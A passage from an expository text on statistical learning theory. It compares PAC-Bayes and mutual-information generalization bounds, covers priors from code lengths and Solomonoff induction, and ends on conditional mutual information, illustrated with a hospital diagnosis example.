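Choosing the best λ requires no correction here, as in the original proof, but it does in a high-probability bound. According to *Information Complexity and Generalization Bounds*, two papers that Hellström and Durisi published in 2020 contain incorrect bounds because they optimize λ without making this correction.

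### A valid prior that nobody can compute

PAC-Bayes proofs require the prior to be the same for every training set. P_W meets this condition because it depends on the population of patients and on the algorithm, but not on which patients were sampled. A PAC-Bayes bound with π = P_W therefore holds with the usual confidence 1 − δ.

However, the hospital can't evaluate it. To estimate P_W by brute force, the hospital would have to collect many fresh sets of n patients and run the algorithm on each, and with that many patients it could test its rule directly. Computing a number from the mutual-information bound likewise requires replacing I(W;S) with an upper limit derived from knowledge of the algorithm or the population.

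| | PAC-Bayes bound with a chosen prior | Mutual-information bound |
|---|---|---|
| Can the hospital compute it? | Yes | Only with some knowledge of the population |
| Which output distributions does it cover? | All of them at once | That of one algorithm |
| What does it guarantee? | A small average gap for the records in hand, with probability at least 1 − δ | A small gap on average over training sets |
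| Information term | D(ρ‖π) for these records | I(W;S), the smallest average that any prior allows |

The second row matters when the hospital tries several algorithms and keeps the one that looks best on its records. The PAC-Bayes bound needs no correction for this, but to use a mutual-information bound, the hospital has to treat the whole procedure, including the selection, as a new algorithm with its own I(W;S).

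### One inequality for both kinds of bound

Tong Zhang had published an inequality that yields both bounds in 2006, in *Information-theoretic upper and lower bounds for statistical estimation*. For λ > 0, define

M(w) = −(n/λ) ln E[ exp( −(λ/n) ℓ(w, Z) ) ],

a stand-in for the population loss. It is never larger than L(w), and for losses in [0, 1] it is smaller by at most λ/(8n). Zhang's information exponential inequality states that for every posterior ρ, including one that depends on S,

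E_S[ exp( λ E_{w∼ρ}[ M(w) − L_S(w) ] − D(ρ‖π) ) ] ≤ 1.

For a fixed w, the examples are independent, so the average of exp(−λL_S(w)) over the sample is a product of n equal factors and equals exp(−λM(w)). The average of exp(λ(M(w) − L_S(w))) is therefore 1. Averaging over w ∼ π, swapping the order of the two averages and applying the Donsker–Varadhan inequality gives the result.

If the exponential of a random quantity averages at most 1, then by Markov's inequality the quantity exceeds ln(1/δ) with probability at most δ, which gives Catoni's 2003 bound. By Jensen's inequality, the quantity's own average is also at most zero, which gives the average bound above and, with π = P_W, the mutual-information bound. The inequality does not need a bounded loss. Boundedness or a similar condition is needed only to convert M(w) back into L(w). For losses of exactly 0 or 1, keeping M(w) in its exact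 form gives Catoni's 2007 bound.

Researchers in the two fields were slow to connect their results. Alquier finds the optimization over priors in two passages of Catoni's 2007 monograph, years before the first mutual-information bounds for learning. He suspects that PAC-Bayes researchers often fail to cite Zhang because Zhang called his results "information theoretic". He also infers that Xu and Raginsky did not know the PAC-Bayes literature, because their 2017 bound is almost identical to one already in it. Bassily and colleagues did use a PAC-Bayes theorem that year in one of their four proofs that low mutual information implies a small generalization gap.

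Alquier credits Negrea, Haghifam and colleagues (2019) with stating the connection explicitly in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGLD via Data-Dependent Estimates*. In *Information Complexity and Generalization Bounds* (2021), Banerjee and Montúfar derived both PAC-Bayes and mutual-information bounds from Zhang's inequality. The same year, Grünwald, Steinke and Zakynthinou unified the two in a different way and referred back to Catoni. Hellström and colleagues call the two frameworks "intimately connected" in the 2025 edition of their monograph. Khribch and Alquier (2026), in *Convergence of Statistical Estimators via Mutual Information Bounds*, describe mutual-information bounds as optimized PAC-Bayes bounds.

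### The price of confidence

An average guarantee leaves open how often the gap is large. Bassily and colleagues prove that if the output carries at most d bits of information about the training set, then

P( |gen(W, S)| > ε ) < (d + 1) / (2nε² − 1).

Reducing this probability to δ requires a number of examples that grows in proportion to 1/δ. For an algorithm that chooses among 512 rules, d is at most 9. With ε = 0.05, the theorem requires 40,200 patients for 95% confidence and about 2 million for 99.9%, while the union bound over the same rules requires 1,986 and 2,768 respectively.

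A PAC-Bayes argument shows where the factor 1/δ comes from. With P_W as the prior, the bound depends on D(P_{W|S}‖P_W) for the actual training set and only logarithmically on 1/δ. But the mutual information is only the average of this relative entropy over training sets. Markov's inequality allows the relative entropy to be as large as I(W;S)/δ on a fraction δ of them. This can't happen for the 512 rules with a uniform prior, because the relative entropy is then at most ln 512 on every training set.

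Bassily and colleagues also show by example that the factor is unavoidable. In their example, every patient is sick, and the algorithm has a list of roughly 2^n/n groups, each containing half of all possible patients. If all n records fall within one of these groups, the algorithm predicts "sick" for that group and "healthy" for everyone else. Otherwise it predicts "sick" for everyone. It makes no training errors in either case, but in the first case it is wrong about half of the population. The groups can be chosen so that the first case has probability between 1/n and 4/n. Identifying the group takes about n bits, so the average information is a few bits, however large n is.

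For 1,000 patients, the relative entropy D(P_{W|S}‖P_W) is about 693 nats on the disastrous training sets. The kl bound with prior P_W then limits the error rate to just over 0.5, almost exactly the true value. The PAC-Bayes bound stays valid at high confidence because its information term is large on the training sets where the algorithm overfits, whereas I(W;S) averages that term over all training sets, including the harmless ones.

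Changing the algorithm can restore the logarithmic dependence. Suppose a single run gives a good rule with probability 1/2. Bassily and colleagues run it on log₂(2/δ) separate samples and keep the rule that does best on a further validation set. For δ = 0.001 this takes 11 runs, and the information grows by a factor of about 11.

### Catoni's localization

When the algorithm is a Gibbs posterior, P_W is the average over training sets of the prior reweighted by exp(−λL_S(w)). Catoni approximated it by reweighting with the population loss instead:

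dπ_β/dπ (w) = exp( −βL(w) ) / E_{v∼π}[ exp( −βL(v) ) ].

This localized prior concentrates on good hypotheses without depending on the sample. If 100 of the 1,000 rules in the earlier list have a population loss of 10% and the rest have 30%, a posterior that is uniform over the best 100 has a relative entropy of ln 10 ≈ 2.3 nats with respect to a uniform prior. With β = 100, the localized prior gives each worse rule e^{−20} times the weight of a good one, so the relative entropy of the same posterior is almost zero.

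The hospital does not know L(w), so it cannot compute π_β either. Catoni instead bounded D(ρ‖π_β), with high probability, by the relative entropy of ρ to a prior reweighted with the training loss, plus correction terms. This bound uses a prior that depends on the same records as the posterior and is usually tighter than the original. But it has two parameters to tune, and Alquier knew of no application to neural networks.

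Localization has been more useful for proving how fast methods learn. With a fixed prior, locating each parameter to within the sampling error adds about ½ ln n nats to the relative entropy, so for d parameters the bound on excess loss over the best hypothesis is of order √(d ln n / n). A localized prior is already concentrated at the scale of the sampling error, which removes the logarithm and leaves √(d/n). Both rates improve under a Bernstein condition, to d ln n / n with a fixed prior and d/n with a localized one. This condition requires that a hypothesis with nearly the best population loss also has nearly the same loss as the best one on most examples.

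Khribch and Alquier extend this to statistical estimation, which aims to recover the distribution of the data. For logistic regression, they obtain an error bound of order d/n, compared with d ln(nd)/n in an earlier bound for the same model and prior. Their result also covers the output of a gradient method stopped after finitely many steps, with a separate term for the remaining optimization error.

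### Priors learned from data

A more direct way to approach P_W is to learn a prior from some of the records. The simplest method is to train the prior on one part of the records and evaluate the bound on the rest, which are independent of the prior. This makes n smaller in the bound. With 10,000 patients, a relative entropy of 50 nats and δ = 0.05, the square-root bound adds 0.054 to the training loss. If half of the patients are used to train the prior and the relative entropy falls to 10 nats, the bound adds 0.042 to the loss on the other half.

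Dziugaite and Roy showed in 2018 that the prior can depend on all the records if the method that chooses it is differentially private, meaning that replacing one record changes the probability of any set of priors by a factor of at most e^η. In Alquier's statement of the result, privacy adds nη²/2 + η√(n ln(4/δ)/2) nats to the information term of the kl bound and makes the bound's logarithm slightly larger. For 10,000 patients and δ = 0.05, the added term is about 2 nats at η = 0.01 and 65 nats at η = 0.1, so the prior can follow the data only loosely. *Information Complexity and Generalization Bounds* notes that low mutual information between the records and the prior would not suffice in place of privacy, because it does not make bad events rare enough.

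Negrea and colleagues use learned priors to bound the average gap. They pick m of the n records at random, let the prior π depend on those, and measure the gap on the rest. For losses in [0, 1] their bound is

E[gen(W, S)] ≤ √( E[ D(P_{W|S}‖π) ] / (2(n − m)) ).

A larger m allows a better prior but reduces the denominator. At m = n − 1, the relative entropy has to be n times smaller than at m = 0 to give the same bound.

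Even the best prior of this kind can do worse than P_W. In the earlier example, the algorithm averages n = 100 Gaussian readings and adds noise with standard deviation σ. Given the other 99 readings, the mutual information between the output and the last one is ½ ln(1 + 1/(n²σ²)). At σ = 0.1 this gives a bound of 0.050, compared with 0.042 for the ordinary mutual-information bound. At σ = 0.01 the bounds are 0.42 and 0.11. However, this kind of prior can use actual data, whereas P_W requires the unknown distribution.

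The exchange improves bounds for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which trains a model by gradient steps on small random batches and adds Gaussian noise to each step. Negrea and colleagues found that m = n − 1 was best for their bounds, so their prior predicts each step from all the records but one. When the withheld record is not in the batch, the prediction is exact and the step adds nothing to the relative entropy. Otherwise, the step adds an amount that depends on how much the withheld record's gradient differs from those of the other records. In their experiments, this difference was 100 to 10,000 times smaller than the squared gradient norms in earlier bounds.

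### Block-sample bounds

Frey, Zhu and Gastpar (2026), in *Block-Sample MAC-Bayes Generalization Bounds*, change the posterior instead of the prior. "MAC" stands for "mean approximately correct", a name for PAC-Bayes bounds on the average gap. They divide the training set into J blocks S_1, ..., S_J of m records each. P_{W|S_j} is the distribution of the output for someone who knows only block j, with the other records averaged out. For losses in [0, 1],

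kl( E[L_S(W)] ‖ E[L(W)] ) ≤ (1/n) Σ_j E[ D(P_{W|S_j}‖π) ].

The algorithm still trains on all n records. The decomposition applies to each block separately, so the best prior is again P_W, and the sum becomes Σ_j I(W;S_j). This sum is at most I(W;S) because the records are independent. It can be finite even when I(W;S) is infinite.

The exact average of n Gaussian readings is such a case. But a block of only m < n readings leaves the average uncertain. With a suitable Gaussian prior, the expected relative entropy for each block is m/(2(n − m)) nats, and Pinsker's inequality then limits the average gap to 1/(2√(n − m)). For 100 readings, this bound is 0.050 with blocks of one and 0.071 with blocks of 50.

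The paper's square-root bound has 4n in the denominator, where Pinsker's inequality gives 2n. The bound with 4n cannot be right in general, because in the coin example it would limit the gap to 0.303, but the true gap is 0.4.

Like the mutual-information bound, the block-sample bound depends on the unknown data distribution and covers only the average gap. Frey and colleagues prove that the second limitation is fundamental. For block sizes that grow more slowly than n, they construct a learning problem in which the bound on the average gap shrinks like 1/√n, but no high-probability bound of the form A_n + B_n ln(1/δ) holds if A_n tends to zero and B_n shrinks faster than 1/ln n. In Catoni's bound with λ proportional to √n, the coefficient of ln(1/δ) shrinks much faster than that, like 1/√n.

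Their algorithm, like that of Bassily and colleagues, overfits badly on rare training sets and is perfect on all others. Using the block relative entropies for the actual records, without averaging them, does not help. On the bad training sets they add up to only about ln n, because it is hard to tell from any single block that the whole set is bad. The ordinary PAC-Bayes bound implies that the relative entropy for the full training set is of order n on most of these sets. Markov's inequality turns some block-sample bounds into high-probability statements, but with a factor of 1/δ.

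## What the choice of prior means for simplicity, Bayes' rule and induction

A PAC-Bayes bound holds even if nobody believes the prior, as long as the prior's probabilities add up to at most 1 and the hospital fixes them before looking at the training set. A poor prior only weakens the guarantee. With 1,000 patients and δ = 0.05, lowering a rule's prior probability from 1/2 to one in a billion raises the extra term in the Occam bound from 0.043 to 0.109.

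A Bayesian prior expresses degrees of belief, and the conclusions drawn from it are only as good as those beliefs. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, describes the usual view among Bayesian philosophers that rationality requires coherent beliefs and updating by Bayes' rule but leaves the prior open. On this view, the prior contains the assumptions behind every later inference.

Suppose a hospital's prior belief that a disease is rare is as strong as if it had already seen 1,000 patients, only one of them sick. Then 30 of its next 100 patients are sick. Bayes' rule moves its estimate of the frequency to 31/1,100, or 2.8%, and the hospital is now more than 99.9% sure that the frequency is below 5%. If the true frequency is 30%, this is badly wrong. A PAC-Bayes bound on the squared error of the same posterior starts from the loss on the 100 actual patients. That loss is 0.28, compared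 with 0.21 for the best constant prediction, so the bound reflects the poor fit.

### When the Gibbs posterior is the Bayesian posterior

For one choice of loss and λ, the two approaches give the same posterior. Germain, Bach and colleagues (2016), in *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference*, consider hypotheses that assign a probability to each possible label. They score a hypothesis by its log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the label that occurred. Write p(S|w) for the probability that w gives to all n observed labels together. Then exp(−nL_S(w)) = p(S|w), and the Gibbs posterior with λ = n is

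dρ_n/dπ (w) = p(S|w) / Z,  where Z = E_{w∼π}[ p(S|w) ].

This is Bayes' rule. The normalizing constant Z is the marginal likelihood, the probability that the model gave to the observed labels on average over the prior. The Donsker–Varadhan formula also gives the minimum of the PAC-Bayes objective:

min_ρ { n L_S(ρ) + D(ρ‖π) } = −ln Z.

Bayesians compare models by their marginal likelihoods, and the model with the higher marginal likelihood also has the smaller PAC-Bayes objective. Germain and colleagues credit the identity linking the two quantities to Grünwald, who built on Zhang's work.

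For example, suppose that six of ten patients are sick. A model that gives every patient a probability of 1/2 has −ln Z = 10 ln 2 = 6.93 nats. A more flexible model has an unknown frequency with a uniform prior. At its best setting, 0.6, its total loss is slightly lower, at 6.73 nats. But its loss averaged over the posterior is 7.17 nats, and the relative entropy adds 0.58, so its −ln Z is 7.75, which is worse than the fixed model's. With eight sick patients, the flexible model's −ln Z is 6.20, which is better than the fixed model's 6.93. Bayesians call this penalty for flexibility the Bayesian Occam's razor. Germain and colleagues explain it by assuming only that the examples are independent draws from one distribution, without requiring any of the models to be true.

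The bound requires a bounded loss, but log loss has no upper limit. A hypothesis has infinite loss if it gives probability zero to something that then happens. Alquier remarks that log-likelihoods are rarely bounded. Germain and colleagues first deal with this by giving no prior weight to parameters whose loss can fall outside a fixed range [a, b].

Even then, the bound can be weak. If all predictions lie between 1% and 99%, the log loss lies between 0.01 and 4.6. Suppose −ln Z is 0.4 nats per patient for 1,000 patients. With δ = 0.05, their form of Catoni's 2007 bound gives an upper bound of 1.52 nats on the population loss, while predicting 50% for everyone has a loss of only 0.69. With unlimited data at the same 0.4 nats per patient, the upper bound is still 1.51.

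Catoni's 2003 bound does not converge when λ = n, because the term λ/(8n), multiplied by the squared range of the loss, stays at (b − a)²/8 for every n. (Germain and colleagues write (b − a)²/2, which is four times what Hoeffding's inequality requires.) *Improved PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Linear Regression* (2019) also notes this. With λ = √n the bound does converge, but its minimizer is no longer the Bayesian posterior. The minimizer raises the likelihood to the power 1/√n, so 10,000 patients count as only 100.

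For linear regression, Germain and colleagues replace boundedness with a sub-gamma condition. In their example with Gaussian inputs, this requires the product of each weight's prior variance and the input variance to be below 1/2. The resulting constant doesn't shrink with n, and it depends on the noise level and the true weights, which are unknown in practice.

The marginal likelihood and a PAC-Bayes bound can also rank models differently. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) points out that relative entropy appears directly in −ln Z but under a square root in McAllester's bound. For example, suppose two models make predictions for 10,000 patients, all between 37% and 63% so that the log loss stays below 1. The first has a training loss of 0.60 and a relative entropy of 50 nats, and the second has 0.58 and 200 nats. Per patient, −ln Z is 0.605 for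 the first and 0.600 for the second, so the marginal likelihood ranks the second higher. With δ = 0.05, McAllester's bound is 0.657 for the first and 0.683 for the second, so the bound ranks the first higher.

### Priors from code lengths

A hospital with no opinion about which rules are plausible can base its prior on how long the rules take to write down. Suppose that a code assigns each hypothesis w a string of len(w) bits, and that no string is the beginning of another. Kraft's inequality then states that

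Σ_w 2^{−len(w)} ≤ 1.

To prove it, flip a fair coin repeatedly and write down the results as bits. The sequence begins with the string for w with probability 2^{−len(w)}. It can't begin with the strings for two different hypotheses, so these probabilities add up to at most 1.

The weights π(w) = 2^{−len(w)} therefore form a valid prior, and choosing w costs

ln(1/π(w)) = len(w) ln 2 nats.

A 100-bit description is about 69 nats long. For 10,000 patients and δ = 0.05, the Occam bound then adds 0.060 to the training loss, while a 1,000-bit description adds 0.187. Just as a code gives a prior, every prior on a countable list gives a code, with lengths of log₂(1/π(w)) rounded up. As Sterkenburg stresses, a hypothesis is therefore simple only relative to a code, just as it is probable only relative to a distribution.

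In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior based on every possible computer program. It uses a universal machine, a computer that can run any program, and feeds it random bits. In the notation of Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, the probability of a string x is

M(x) = Σ_p 2^{−len(p)},

where the sum covers every program p whose output begins with x. Short programs contribute most.

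No algorithm can compute M(x) exactly, because no general method can tell whether a program will ever print x. But one can run all programs in parallel and add 2^{−len(p)} for each program p that prints x, and the running total rises towards M(x). Finding one program p that prints x is enough to prove that −ln M(x) ≤ len(p) ln 2.

The Solomonoff prior can be used in a PAC-Bayes bound because overestimating the relative entropy makes the bound looser but leaves it valid. If the hospital compresses its rule with any valid code, the compressed file and a decompressor together form a program that prints the rule, and the length of that program gives an upper limit on the relative entropy. The hospital can also use the code itself as the prior and leave out the decompressor. Researchers bound the error of compressed neural networks this way.

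Solomonoff's method predicts the next bit of a sequence. After seeing x, it gives the next bit b the probability M(xb)/M(x), where M is a weighted mixture of all computable predictors. M(x) is therefore at least any one predictor's weight times the probability that this predictor gave to x. Taking logarithms shows that the mixture's total log loss exceeds the predictor's by at most ln(1/weight). For a predictor with weight 2^{−100}, this limit is about 69 nats in total, even after a million bits. The result holds for every sequence and doesn't assume independent examples.

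### Two equally cheap classes of functions

The code-length bound is not a complete proof of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler explanations, though it looks like one. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives an example that shows what is missing. An unknown function maps whole numbers from 0 to 18 to whole numbers in the same range. A learner sees that it maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and must predict its value at 0.

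Most people would guess f₁(x) = x, which gives 0. But the function

f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) = x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9,

with arithmetic modulo 19, fits the same three points and gives 9. Each function belongs to a class of 19² = 361 functions. The linear class contains all a₁x + a₀, and the cubic class contains all x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀. With a uniform prior on its own class, f₁ costs ln 361 ≈ 5.9 nats, and so does f₂. Their generalization bounds are identical, although only the linear class feels simple.

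Both bounds are valid. If the true function is f₁ and the learner sees 100 random inputs, the linear class yields a perfect fit, and the Occam bound with δ = 0.05 limits its error to 21%. Every function in the cubic class errs on at least 16 of the 19 inputs, so a learner who chose that class would see a high training error and get a poor but correct bound. If the true function is f₂, the two classes swap roles. A small class keeps training and population loss close together, but the bound does not indicate which small class contains a good function.

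Ebtekar and colleagues built the cubic class from the three observations, and a prior chosen that way breaks the rule that π must not depend on the training set. The same prior would be legitimate if someone had written down the class before seeing the data. Polynomial degree is also not a general measure of simplicity. The function that rounds its input down to the nearest multiple of ten is easy to describe, but low-degree polynomials fit it very badly.

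### No free lunch

A learner cannot avoid the problem by giving all functions the same prior probability, because the posterior is then still uniform at every unseen input. For example, 19¹⁶, or about 288 quintillion, functions fit the three observations, and exactly one in 19 of them takes any given value at 0. This is a simple case of the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that no learning method beats chance on average over all possible targets.

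The PAC-Bayes bound is consistent with this result. Suppose the prior is uniform over all functions and no input repeats. Then a fraction 19^{−n} of the functions fit n records, so the relative entropy of the posterior with respect to the prior is n ln 19 nats. With no training errors, the kl bound on the error rate is slightly above 1 − 1/19, the error rate of pure guessing. Each further record adds another ln 19 nats, so more data never brings the bound below that rate.

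Experience does not solve the problem, because learning from past problems which functions to expect is itself a learning problem. After any number of solved problems, every function remains equally represented among the possibilities for the next one. Ebtekar and colleagues make the same point about evolution, using an infinite population in which each creature computes a random function and survives a day only if its function gives the right output for that day's input. If the population starts uniform over all functions, after three days of selection the chance of surviving a fourth, with a new input, is still 1 in 19.

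They respond by favouring accessible methods, meaning those that a short program can produce on a computer that already holds all the information available to the learner. They call this information, q, the learner's vantage point. From an ordinary vantage point, f₁ is accessible after one observation, but singling out f₂ takes about as much information as the three observations contain.

They then prove a bound on the Solomonoff predictor M^q that has access to q. Its total log loss on data x exceeds that of a rival predictor by at most the algorithmic mutual information between the rival's code p and x, plus a constant that depends only on the reference computer. This mutual information is ln( M^{p,q}(x) / M^q(x) ), which measures how much more predictable x becomes given p as well as q. They also prove that no short program can be expected to create much of this information, even if it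 uses random numbers. A rival can therefore predict x much better than M^q only if its code already contains information about x that q lacks.

The result limits how much better than M^q any realistic alternative could predict, but it doesn't guarantee that M^q will predict well, as Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge. It is also specific to log loss. If a predictor has to commit to 0 or 1 at each step, some sequence makes it wrong every time, while either "always 0" or "always 1" is right at least half the time on that sequence.

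### Objections to universal induction

In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) had made the stronger claim that Solomonoff induction solves the problem of inductive inference. The obvious objection is that the prior depends on the choice of universal computer. One with a one-bit instruction for f₂ would give f₂ about half of the prior probability. Defenders reply that the predictions of different Solomonoff priors converge as data accumulate.

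Neth (2022) shows in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* why this reply is not enough. The Solomonoff prior is not computable, so no scientist or machine can use it. Defenders can answer this objection by recommending computable approximations, but two approximations need not converge on the same predictions, which undermines the earlier reply.

Sterkenburg traces the underlying conflict to an argument that Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 1/2. The predictor loses at least ln 2 nats on every bit, or at least 693 nats after 1,000 bits. But the sequence is computable, so a program that generates it would lose nothing, which means that no computable method can keep its loss close to that of every other computable method on all sequences.

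He also doubts that the theory depends on simplicity. The limit on the loss holds because the mixture gives every computable predictor some positive weight, and any other set of positive weights would give a guarantee of the same form. The advice to approximate Solomonoff induction gives almost no guidance, since any computable method counts as an approximation of it for some machine. He recommends thinking hard about what a given method assumes and where those assumptions are appropriate.

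Putting existing knowledge into q, as Ebtekar and colleagues do, makes the choice of machine much less arbitrary, but it gives up the idea of a prior that is right for everyone. Two learners with different information have different priors, and this approach gives neither of them a reason to think that their prior fits the world.

### A guarantee relative to a prior

A more modest defence of Occam's razor survives these objections. Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, starts from the fact that choosing the hypothesis that best fits the data is reliable only within classes of limited capacity. In a 2026 sequel on regularization, he extends the argument to methods that trade training loss against complexity. Anyone who wants training loss to be a good guide to population loss has to give up some fit for simplicity. The argument defends simplicity as a means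 to that end and does not assume that the truth is simple.

The same reasoning applies to priors. By Kraft's inequality, no code can give descriptions of 20 bits or fewer to more than 2²⁰ hypotheses, about a million. The earlier example has 19¹⁹ functions, or about 2⁸¹, so under any prior almost all of them need long descriptions. The learner therefore has to favour a few hypotheses, but the inequality does not determine which ones. If the learner favours the wrong ones, the training loss or the relative entropy will be high, and both are visible before anyone relies on the rule.

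Sterkenburg cautions that a bound holding for 95% of training sets does not by itself imply a 95% probability that the rule is good, given the hospital's actual training set. That conclusion needs a further step, such as a policy of acting on procedures that rarely fail.

### Different parameters for the same function

The equal treatment of f₁ and f₂ reflects a general property of relative entropy. Applying the same invertible relabelling of the hypotheses to both prior and posterior leaves D(ρ‖π) unchanged, because the data-processing inequality applies to both the relabelling and its inverse. Adding (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) to every function is such a relabelling, and it turns the linear class into the cubic class. Ebtekar and colleagues conclude that PAC-Bayes bounds on the gap do not favour any particular kind of function.

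Many models, however, have several parameter settings that compute the same function. Mapping parameters to functions is then not invertible, and by the data-processing inequality it can only reduce the relative entropy or leave it as it was. The training and population losses stay the same because they depend only on the function. Aladrah and Anselmi (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds on Quotient Parameter Spaces*, use the chain rule to calculate the excess:

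D(parameters) = D(functions) + the average relative entropy among parameters that compute the same function.

Different parameters can give the same function. In the predictor f(x) = acx, for example, multiplying a by 10 and dividing c by 10 doesn't change the predictions. Suppose that the prior for each parameter is a standard Gaussian, and that the posterior for each is a Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1. The relative entropy of the posterior with respect to the prior is 4.6 nats. After the rescaling, a has mean 10 and standard deviation 1, while c has mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.01. The posterior distribution over functions is the same, but the relative entropy computed over parameters is now 54.1 nats.

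In a neural network, reordering the units of a hidden layer also leaves the function unchanged. With 100 distinct units there are 100! orderings. If the prior gives every ordering the same probability and the posterior concentrates on one, the relative entropy calculated from parameters exceeds the one calculated from functions by ln 100! ≈ 364 nats. For 10,000 patients, that excess alone would make the square-root term 0.13. A bound calculated from parameters is still valid, but it can be much looser than the same bound calculated from functions.

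Even a prior that looks neutral over parameters can strongly favour some functions. Sterkenburg discusses experiments by Mingard and colleagues (2025), who drew the parameters of small networks at random and recorded which functions of yes-or-no inputs the networks computed. Functions that a standard compression algorithm could describe briefly came up far more often. Sterkenburg considers this result interesting but only a starting point, because it remains to be explained which kinds of data suit that preference.

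Aladrah and Anselmi build a prior over functions from this kind of architectural preference, giving each function a weight that reflects the geometric volume of the parameter settings that compute it. Compared with a neutral prior over functions, their prior reduced the relative entropy between functions by 41% on average, and the bound by 21%, in a regression experiment where each model weight was a product of two parameters. The improvement was smaller in an experiment on the query and key matrices of an attention layer, and it depended on the scale of the prior.

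## Finer measures for when mutual information is infinite or loose

The mutual information I(W;S) also includes information about details of the training set that don't affect the loss, so it is infinite for a threshold set at the exact average of a continuous blood marker. Later bounds use smaller quantities, several of which stay finite in this case.

### One example at a time

The training loss is an average over examples, so the average gap depends only on how W relates to each example separately. Yuheng Bu, Shaofeng Zou and Venugopal Veeravalli use this fact in *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error*. For losses in [0, 1], their bound is

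| E[gen(W, S)] | ≤ (1/n) Σ_i √( I(W;Z_i) / 2 ).

The proof starts from the fact that the average gap equals the average over i of E[ℓ(W, Z)] − E[ℓ(W, Z_i)], where Z is a new record. Each difference is the average gap of an algorithm that trains on Z_i alone and whose internal randomness includes the other records. The mutual-information bound with n = 1 limits this difference to √(I(W;Z_i)/2).

The chain rule shows that the result is never worse than the original bound. It splits the total information into

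I(W;S) = Σ_i I(W;Z_i | Z_1, ..., Z_{i−1}),

where each term is the mutual information between W and Z_i for someone who already knows the earlier records, averaged over those records. Because the records are independent, this term equals the information that W and the earlier records together give about Z_i. That is at least I(W;Z_i), since ignoring the earlier records cannot add information. The sum of the I(W;Z_i) is therefore at most I(W;S). The square root is concave, so the average of the square roots is at most the square root of the average, which is at most √(I(W;S)/(2n)).

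The per-example bound can be much tighter than the bound based on I(W;S). Suppose the training set S is a series of two or more fair coin flips, and W records whether the number of heads is odd. W is independent of each flip on its own, so the per-example bound and the average gap are both zero, even though I(W;S) is ln 2 nats.

For the average of n Gaussian readings, the squared correlation between W and any one reading is 1/n. The mutual information between two Gaussian variables with squared correlation r² is −½ ln(1 − r²), so

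I(W;Z_i) = ½ ln( n/(n − 1) ).

For 100 readings, this is about 0.005 nats, so the per-example bound for a loss in [0, 1] is 0.050, the same as the block-sample bound with blocks of size one.

Squared error is unbounded, so it needs a more general version of the theorem, which controls the exponential average of the loss when W and Z are independent. If W predicts a new reading and the readings have variance σ², this version bounds the average gap by 0.143σ² for 100 readings. The true gap is 2σ²/n, or 0.02σ². The bound shrinks like 1/√n and the true gap like 1/n, so at 10,000 readings the bound is about 70 times too large.

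In another example from the same paper, the records are points in the plane drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution, and the algorithm outputs the direction of their average. The loss is minus the component of a record along that direction. I(W;S) is infinite, but the true average gap for n records is √(π/(2n)), or about 0.125 when n = 100. For large n, I(W;Z_i) is about π/(4n), so the bound for this loss, √(2I(W;Z_i)), nearly equals the true gap. If the algorithm instead outputs a random direction 95% of the time, the gap and the bound both fall to about 5% of their former values, while I(W;S) remains infinite.

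The per-example quantity I(W;Z_i) is also easier to estimate in simulations than I(W;S). Bu and colleagues estimated it by training a logistic regression with two features on 5,000 independent data sets. Their estimated bound fell at a similar rate to the true gap as n grew. Estimating I(W;S) would have been impractical because the whole training set contains 3n numbers, compared with three for a single example.

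### The doubled sample

Even the information about one example can be infinite. Suppose an algorithm outputs the first patient's exact record. This output is independent of the other n − 1 records, so for a loss in [0, 1] the average gap is at most 1/n. But if the record contains a continuous measurement, I(W;Z_1) is infinite.

Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020), in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*, avoid this by measuring how well someone could recognize the training records, instead of how well they could reconstruct them. The construction has three steps:

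1. Draw n pairs of records, (Z_{i,0}, Z_{i,1}), all independently from P_Z. Call the full set of 2n records Z̃.
2. Toss a fair coin U_i for each pair, and put Z_{i,U_i} into the training set S. The other member of the pair is a "ghost" record, which exists only in the analysis.
3. Train W on S, and measure how much W reveals about the coins U = (U_1, ..., U_n) to someone who can see all 2n records.

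The result is the conditional mutual information,

CMI = I(W;U | Z̃).

Conditional mutual information (CMI) is at most n ln 2 nats, the entropy of n fair coins. An algorithm that publishes k exact records and ignores the rest has a CMI of k ln 2. Publishing one patient's record thus adds 0.69 nats to CMI, but would add an infinite amount to ordinary mutual information.

CMI is also never larger than I(W;S). The pairs and the coins together determine S, and W depends on them only through S, so I(W;S) = I(W;Z̃) + I(W;U|Z̃). The second term is CMI, and the first is never negative. Grünwald, Steinke and Zakynthinou (2021), in *PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information*, credit this comparison to Haghifam and colleagues.

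For losses in [0, 1], the bound is

| E[gen(W, S)] | ≤ √( 2 CMI / n ).

For the proof, fix the 2n records. The average loss on the ghost records minus the average loss on the training records is

(1/n) Σ_i (1 − 2U_i) ( ℓ(W, Z_{i,1}) − ℓ(W, Z_{i,0}) ),

and its expected value is the average gap. If W were independent of the coins, each term of the sum would be a number between −1 and 1 with a random sign. Hoeffding's inequality would then limit the average of exp(λ × the difference) to exp(λ²/(2n)). The Donsker–Varadhan inequality charges CMI for the actual dependence, so the average gap is at most CMI/λ + λ/(2n), and λ = √(2n CMI) gives the result.

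The loss differences range over [−1, 1], which is twice as wide as [0, 1], so the CMI bound is twice the mutual-information bound when CMI equals I(W;S). The CMI bound is smaller only if CMI is less than a quarter of I(W;S). It is below 1 only if CMI is less than n/2 nats, which is 72% of the maximum CMI.

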